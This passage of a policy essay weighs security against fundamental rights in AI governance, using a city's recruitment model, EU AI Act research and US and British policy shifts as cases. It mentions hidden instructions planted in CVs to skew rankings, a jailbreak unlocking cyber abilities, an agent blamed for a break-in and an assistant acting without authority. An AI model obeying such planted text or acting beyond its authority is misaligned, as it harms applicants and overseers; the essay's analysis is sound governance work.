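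The fact that an organisation overlooked a harm isn't enough to show that its security team should answer to the people affected. A regulator could order every supplier to compare a CV's visible text with its extracted text, without consulting applicants. Supporters of accountability to affected people offer two further reasons. The first is that affected people know things the organisation doesn't. A blind applicant could have warned the city that her CV contains text that doesn't appear on the page. The second is that people are entitled to an explanation and a remedy when a public body wrongs them, even if they have nothing to teach it. Evidence can support the first reason, but the second is a moral and legal claim that no risk estimate can prove or refute. Together they justify a duty to consult applicants about a system that assesses them and to answer their complaints, but not a duty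 to consult them about the firewall.

*Who Is AI Risk For?* (Domino and Weedon, 2026) argues that public discussion treats risk as a property of the model, and that words such as "mitigations" and "safeguards" draw attention to technical fixes and away from rights, accountability and remedy. It cites the Hugging Face break-in, which news reports blamed on a rogue agent. METR's investigators left governance outside their scope, although their report described several human design decisions that contributed. The essay is good evidence of how people talked about the incident, but it doesn't show that different words would have led to a different decision. Better isolation would have protected Hugging Face however people described the risk.

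### Risk society, and whose voices count

The sociologist Ulrich Beck developed a theory that helps explain this complaint. He argued that industrial societies increasingly worry about dangers they produce themselves, such as pollution and nuclear accidents. These dangers cross borders, and ordinary people often can't detect them without experts. Governments and companies struggle to control them, and scientific research often adds uncertainty, which weakens trust in experts. A city that can't tell whether its recruitment model has a backdoor is in a similar position.

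Vulpe and colleagues (2024) applied Beck's theory to the technology magazine WIRED in *AI and cybersecurity*. From 138 search results for articles on AI and cybersecurity published between March 2023 and April 2024, they chose 30 and coded them paragraph by paragraph. They found Beck's main themes, including global risks, unequal harm, and a tendency to make individuals responsible for protecting themselves. This is weak support for Beck, because the team looked specifically for passages that matched his theory. Their findings about who spoke in the articles depend less on the theory. Officials, security experts and company representatives dominated, and the only affected citizen was an anonymous Turkish victim of a cryptocurrency theft. Thirty articles from one magazine can't establish whom security teams consult, but the pattern is consistent with the claim that they seldom hear from the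 people affected.

In his doctoral thesis at Vilnius University, Lingevičius reviews critics of Beck who object that he treated risks as existing whether or not anyone notices them. They argue that people make something a risk by deciding to name it, measure it and act on it. Both views fit part of the city's experience. The model marked down second-language writers before anyone noticed, but the harm entered the risk register only because the supplier decided to test for it.

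### Two security logics

A security logic is the reasoning used to decide what to protect, what counts as a danger and which responses are legitimate. International relations scholars have described two security logics relevant to AI.

Securitisation is the older idea and comes from the Copenhagen School, a group of researchers that includes Ole Wæver and Barry Buzan. In their theory, a political leader declares that something threatens the survival of a state or a people. If the audience accepts this, the leader can justify measures that would normally be unacceptable, such as restricting rights or skipping the usual procedures.

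By 2012 some writers were arguing that risk had become the new security. They feared that governments were making exceptional measures permanent and using them against merely potential dangers. Corry (2012), in *Securitisation and 'riskification'*, took up this claim and described a separate logic, riskification, in which officials justify a long-term programme of governance by pointing to conditions that could make harm possible. The comparison below follows the version in Lingevičius and adds examples from AI.

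| | Securitisation | Riskification |
|---|---|---|
| Concern | A threat to survival | Conditions that make harm possible |
| Time | Immediate | Long-term |
| Response | Exceptional measures | Rules, assessments and routine management |
| Aim | Defence and deterrence | Mitigation |
| Example | An emergency order to withdraw a model | The EU AI Act's duty to manage risks continuously |

The US government came close to pure securitisation in June 2026. Shortly after Anthropic released its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, an export control directive led the company to suspend access to them. Officials cited national security and a possible jailbreak that could unlock offensive cyber abilities, which Anthropic disputed. According to Domino and Weedon, the government gave no clear process or standard of evidence and later lifted the restrictions. Anthropic then published a scale for rating the severity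 of jailbreaks and a programme for reporting them, which are riskification measures.

If the jailbreak was as dangerous as officials feared, months of consultation would have given attackers time to use it. But outsiders can't judge whether an emergency order was justified if nobody has said what evidence it required. A published severity scale gives them criteria for checking such decisions, though a company that writes its own scale also decides what counts as severe.

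The two logics can also work together. Methmann and Rothe (2012), in *Politics for the day after tomorrow*, found that politicians often describe climate change in apocalyptic terms but rarely adopt exceptional measures. The alarming language mostly helps to legitimise routine risk management. AI policy partly follows the same pattern. In the joint statement *The next phase of artificial intelligence* (Ethics Advice Mechanism, November 2026), the European Commission's chief scientific advisers and its ethics group call AI an exceptional technology for which traditional guard rails no longer suffice. They then recommend enforcing existing law, monitoring, independent evaluation and incident reporting.

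### What the EU set out to protect

Lingevičius used riskification to study the EU's AI policy from 2018 to 2024. He collected 75 documents from EU institutions and interviewed 11 people involved in the policy, about a fifth of those he approached. He then extracted 658 passages that referred to risk and sorted them by what the EU wanted to protect, what might harm it, how the EU would govern the danger, and how the EU dealt with other powers.

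He concludes that the EU mainly wants to protect fundamental rights and a democratic political system. The documents describe three sources of harm: intrusion into private life, discrimination, and AI that acts independently of human control. The EU responds with regulation and assessments, and avoids emergency powers. His selection method favours that conclusion, because it would have excluded any passage that mentioned threats but not risk. But the AI Act's risk tiers and years of preparation are independent evidence that he is broadly right.

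Lingevičius calls the result "agentic security", the protection of people's ability to keep control and make decisions in a world with AI. He introduces the term for the relationship between people and machines because older terms don't quite fit: national security concerns states, and societal security concerns a group's ability to preserve its language, culture and identity. If the city's assistant cancelled meetings without authority, it would breach agentic security even if it treated every applicant fairly.

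He also criticises the idea for assuming a clear line between human and machine decisions, which people blur whenever they delegate. He cites reports about Lavender, an AI program the Israeli army used to select targets. According to these reports, people were formally in control but did little more than confirm the program's choices. The city's officer, who has two minutes per ranking, could end up in the same position.

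OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, aims to protect almost the same thing, humanity's control over its future. The company proposes limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people, with proof of adequate safeguards required at each threshold. But a rejected applicant needs control on a much smaller scale, such as the power to challenge a score, and a model could satisfy OpenAI's limits without giving her that power.

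### When politics becomes administration

Lingevičius mainly criticises the EU for turning political choices into technical administration. How much discrimination to tolerate is a political question, but the AI Act leaves much of it to suppliers, standards bodies and expert panels. When the Commission recruited scientific experts to help enforce the Act, it asked for expertise in areas such as risk assessment methods and computed thresholds. Lingevičius observes that the profile largely left out ethicists and human rights lawyers. He also notes that the Commission's summary of its public consultation emphasised broad agreement, although rights groups and industry associations openly disagreed about how strict the law should be.

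The charge is less convincing about how the law was made than about how it is enforced. AlgorithmWatch, a German campaign group, wanted users of high-risk systems to assess the effect on fundamental rights before deploying them. The final Act requires this of public bodies and some companies, so at least part of a political demand became law. Experts are also needed, because public debate cannot establish whether a filter catches 80% of hidden instructions. But an official can publish the measured result and let elected representatives decide whether it is acceptable.

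OpenAI favours using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations to set the thresholds in its proposal. It acknowledges that society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence. But if governments adopted perplexity thresholds, the people who choose the test text and the cut-off would make much of that decision.

### What a combined procedure would look like

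Nobody has yet tested a complete procedure that joins the two approaches. The Ethics Advice Mechanism statement comes close. It recommends a proportionate, risk-based approach that always safeguards security, fundamental rights, democratic accountability and human agency. It would let low-risk uses proceed faster and require stronger testing for those that are highly autonomous or hard to reverse. But a city can't always safeguard both security and rights when they conflict, so a workable procedure also needs to set the order in which to consider them.

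The city would begin with fixed limits, drawn from the law and approved by its elected council. One limit might be that no applicant is rejected solely because a security filter flagged the CV. The security team would then rank the risks and compare only the treatments that respect the limits.

Suppose the supplier offers two versions of the hidden-text filter, and each stops 80% of manipulated rankings. The cheaper version rejects flagged CVs automatically, while the other sends them to an officer to read. The filter flags 30% of the 200 blind or partially sighted applicants and 2% of the other 19,800, a total of 456 honest people.

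| Option | Yearly cost | City's loss avoided | Displaced applicants' loss avoided | Honest applicants rejected by the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | $0 | $0 | $0 | 0 |
| Automatic rejection | $500 | $800 | $3,200 | 456 |
| Officer reads flagged CVs | $3,000 | $800 | $3,200 | 0, if the officer makes no mistakes |

If the city considers only its own money, it will choose automatic rejection, which leaves it $300 better off. The limit removes that option before the ranking starts. The officer's review is $1,000 better than the other remaining option once the displaced applicants' losses are counted.

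A full cost-benefit analysis would also rule out automatic rejection here. If one applicant in 30 gets an interview, people lose about 15 interviews through 456 wrongful rejections, a loss worth around $30,000. If the supplier reduced the filter's errors by 95%, however, the loss to honest applicants would fall to about $1,500, which is less than the $2,500 the city saves by not paying the officer. The analysis would then favour automatic rejection, even though it would turn away 23 honest applicants a year, three of them blind or partially sighted. The limit would still forbid it, at a cost of about $1,000 a year, and the council should know that figure when it votes.

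The city also has to hear from affected people before it buys the system, while it can still change the requirements. It could ask a disability organisation, the staff union and a random sample of recent applicants to comment on the limits and the planned tests. It should publish the comments it rejected and its reasons, so that the consultation doesn't become a formality. If applicants later have complaints, someone outside the personnel department needs to hear them.

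After an incident, the city would review both its estimates and its limits. The review should include near misses, as the EU advisers recommend. If an officer clears an honest CV that the filter flagged, nobody is harmed, but the record shows who would have been without the officer. After a review, the security team could change treatments on its own authority, but only the council could loosen a limit.

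### Two ways to settle a conflict

Some conflicts arise inside the limits, where security and a right are both legitimate concerns. European courts have a standard test for such cases. Under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, a restriction on a right must have a basis in law, leave the core of the right intact, serve a legitimate aim, and be necessary and proportionate. A restriction is necessary if no less intrusive measure would work as well, and proportionate if the burden on the people affected isn't excessive for what it achieves.

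A cost-benefit test adds up the gains and losses of each option and favors the one with the highest total, regardless of who gains or loses. The two tests often agree, since a measure that achieves nothing fails both. They disagree mostly when a measure brings a large total benefit but harms a few people, or when a gentler measure exists but costs more.

### Keeping records against privacy

The record that investigators need of what the recruitment assistant read is another copy of every applicant's CV, which someone might steal.

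Suppose the city could keep full records for 60 days and trace 80% of attacks, or keep them for two years and trace 95%. At 20,000 applications a year, it would hold about 3,300 CVs or 40,000. If the chance of a leak is 1% a year and a leak costs each applicant $100, the expected yearly loss is $3,300 or $40,000. Keeping records for two years therefore adds $36,700 to the expected yearly loss. If tracing an attack recovers its whole cost, the extra 15 percentage points of tracing justify this only when attacks cost at least $245,000 a year. The city should therefore choose 60 days. A bank with the same number of records and attacks that cost $1 million a year should choose two years.

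Under a rights test, the bank would have to consider whether a less intrusive method would be enough. After 60 days, it could keep full texts only from sessions that a monitor had flagged and store just checksums of the rest. If a dispute arose a year later and the applicant produced the CV, the checksum would show whether the model had read that exact file. If the bank could trace nearly as many attacks this way, keeping everything for two years would be hard to defend as necessary, even though the bank's calculation favours it.

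The EU's Court of Justice faced a similar problem in 2014, when it annulled a directive that required telephone and internet companies to retain data about nearly everyone's communications for at least six months. The court objected partly because the directive did not distinguish suspects from everyone else. It has since allowed general retention when a state faces a serious threat to national security. This leaves some room for securitisation, but the state must have evidence of the threat and limit how long the retention lasts.

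### Restricting capable models against defenders' access

Suppose a model is good at finding software flaws, and that releasing it to everyone would cause 1,500 extra break-ins a year and help defenders prevent 1,000. Limiting it to vetted defenders would cause 50 and prevent 600, and withdrawing it would do neither. Vetted access is the best option under a cost-benefit test because it results in 550 fewer break-ins a year. These numbers are invented, and in practice nobody has good estimates of how many break-ins each option would cause or prevent.

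A rights test also favours vetted access over withdrawal, because vetted access protects the public with a smaller restriction. But the test gives less guidance on access than on records, because a hospital has no established right to use a particular AI model. It has only a weaker claim, based for example on its patients' interest in a secure service. The test is more useful for examining how the decision was made. A hospital that fails the vetting should learn why and be able to appeal. By Domino and Weedon's account, the June directive lacked the clear process and evidence that such a review would need.

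The total number of break-ins can fall while the remaining ones are unfairly distributed. If vetting favours large companies, for example, small hospitals may suffer most of the remaining attacks. The benefit of a restriction also shrinks as open models catch up. Both tests therefore support an expiry date, after which the government or developer has to justify the restriction again.

### When a rule about values distorts the output

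In February 2024 Google suspended Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people. Google had tuned the model to show a diverse range of people, and the model did so even in historical scenes where this was plainly inaccurate. President Trump cited similar examples in a July 2025 executive order requiring federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. That order also regulates values, because someone has to decide what counts as neutral.

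The city could have the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose 400 applicants mention an illness or disability, and the model unfairly marks down 40 of them. The supplier responds by removing all health information before scoring. But some applicants had mentioned an illness to explain a career break, and 15 of them now lose points because the gap looks unexplained.

The rule passes a cost-benefit test because 15 people is fewer than 40. A rights test requires comparing the rule with alternatives. For example, the reading model could report a "break for a protected reason" without naming the reason. If only five people then lost points unfairly, this method would do better on both tests, as long as it was cheap. If it was expensive, the cruder rule might still do better on a cost-benefit test. Expense would be a weaker justification under a rights test, although cost does count under EU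 law in deciding what adjustments an employer must make for disabled people.

Whichever rule the city uses, its investigators need the original text, because a summary that leaves out sensitive passages could also leave out an instruction an attacker hid among them.

### Objections

Many lawyers and philosophers would reject any scheme that weighs rights against staff costs, because a right that gives way whenever the total benefit is large enough offers little protection. Fixed limits partly meet this objection by ruling out some options regardless of their benefits. But a statistical system will still make some errors, and a rule against discrimination doesn't settle whether the city should use a model that treats one applicant in a thousand unfairly. Human officers also make biased decisions, and the law responds by requiring precautions and a remedy. It would be reasonable to require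 the same for the model.

Auditors have a different worry, that "ethics" is too vague to check. In 2020 the Commission's expert group on AI published a self-assessment list with seven requirements, including transparency, fairness and societal well-being. Lingevičius finds that these still need translating into something an assessor can measure, which is some evidence for the auditors' worry. Two honest auditors could easily disagree about whether a recruitment model supports societal well-being, but they are much less likely to disagree about whether an officer read every flagged CV, or whether scores fell by more than an agreed amount when the same facts appeared in less fluent English. This is a good reason for audit forms to name specific rights and tests instead of using the word "ethics".

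A broad idea of security can also justify more control over people. If it includes protecting democracy and human agency, a government can present almost any surveillance as a security measure. Lingevičius mentions that Hungary's parliament banned Pride events and allowed the authorities to identify participants by facial recognition, and that critics of the AI Act consider its exceptions for law enforcement too wide. Rights-based limits are supposed to prevent such abuse, but they can't where legislators write exceptions into them. The risk is smaller if the law protects applicants in the name of equality or privacy rather than security.

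Engineers may fear that compliance will displace their work. Suppose the city's only security specialist has 200 hours a year for the recruitment system. If the rights assessment takes 80 of them, only 120 remain for work such as restricting permissions and testing updates, and the applicants the assessment was meant to protect may end up worse off. Sharing evidence reduces the work, because one set of test CVs can reveal both hidden-text attacks and bias. But the city would still need extra staff time, and a procedure that doesn't allow for it will produce documents without protecting applicants. Lingevičius has almost the opposite fear, that technical work will crowd out political judgement. Both problems can occur in the same organisation if engineers spend their time filling in forms that no politician reads.

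### The American and British turn to national security

While the EU was joining security to rights, the United States and Britain began to separate them. President Biden's executive order on AI, described in one of the WIRED articles in Vulpe and colleagues' sample, singled out the danger of discrimination in housing and healthcare. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The following month the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, whose work on risk concentrates on threats such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

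The November 2026 elections may not reverse the American trend. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, reports that Democrats won at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats. That is short of the 290 and 67 votes needed to override a presidential veto, and Trump opposes binding AI regulation. Wiblin expects bipartisan support for stopping the theft of model weights and for stronger export controls. He also sees possible majorities for whistleblower protection, incident reporting and "kill switches". None of these measures deals with discrimination. Wiblin writes as an advocate for preventing AI disasters, so his list may leave out other bills that could pass.

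There is a fair case for the narrower focus. A specialised institute can build a simulated company network and test whether a model can take it over, which an equality regulator can't do. Decisions about bias involve disputed values, and legislators and courts have a better claim to make them than government scientists do. Changing the institute's name also leaves all other laws in force.

The separation works only if some other body looks for the harms that the security institute leaves out. The Equality Act still applies to recruitment in Britain, so a city that automatically rejects blind applicants' CVs could lose a discrimination case. But someone has to bring the case, and an applicant who receives an ordinary rejection letter has no reason to suspect an automatic filter.
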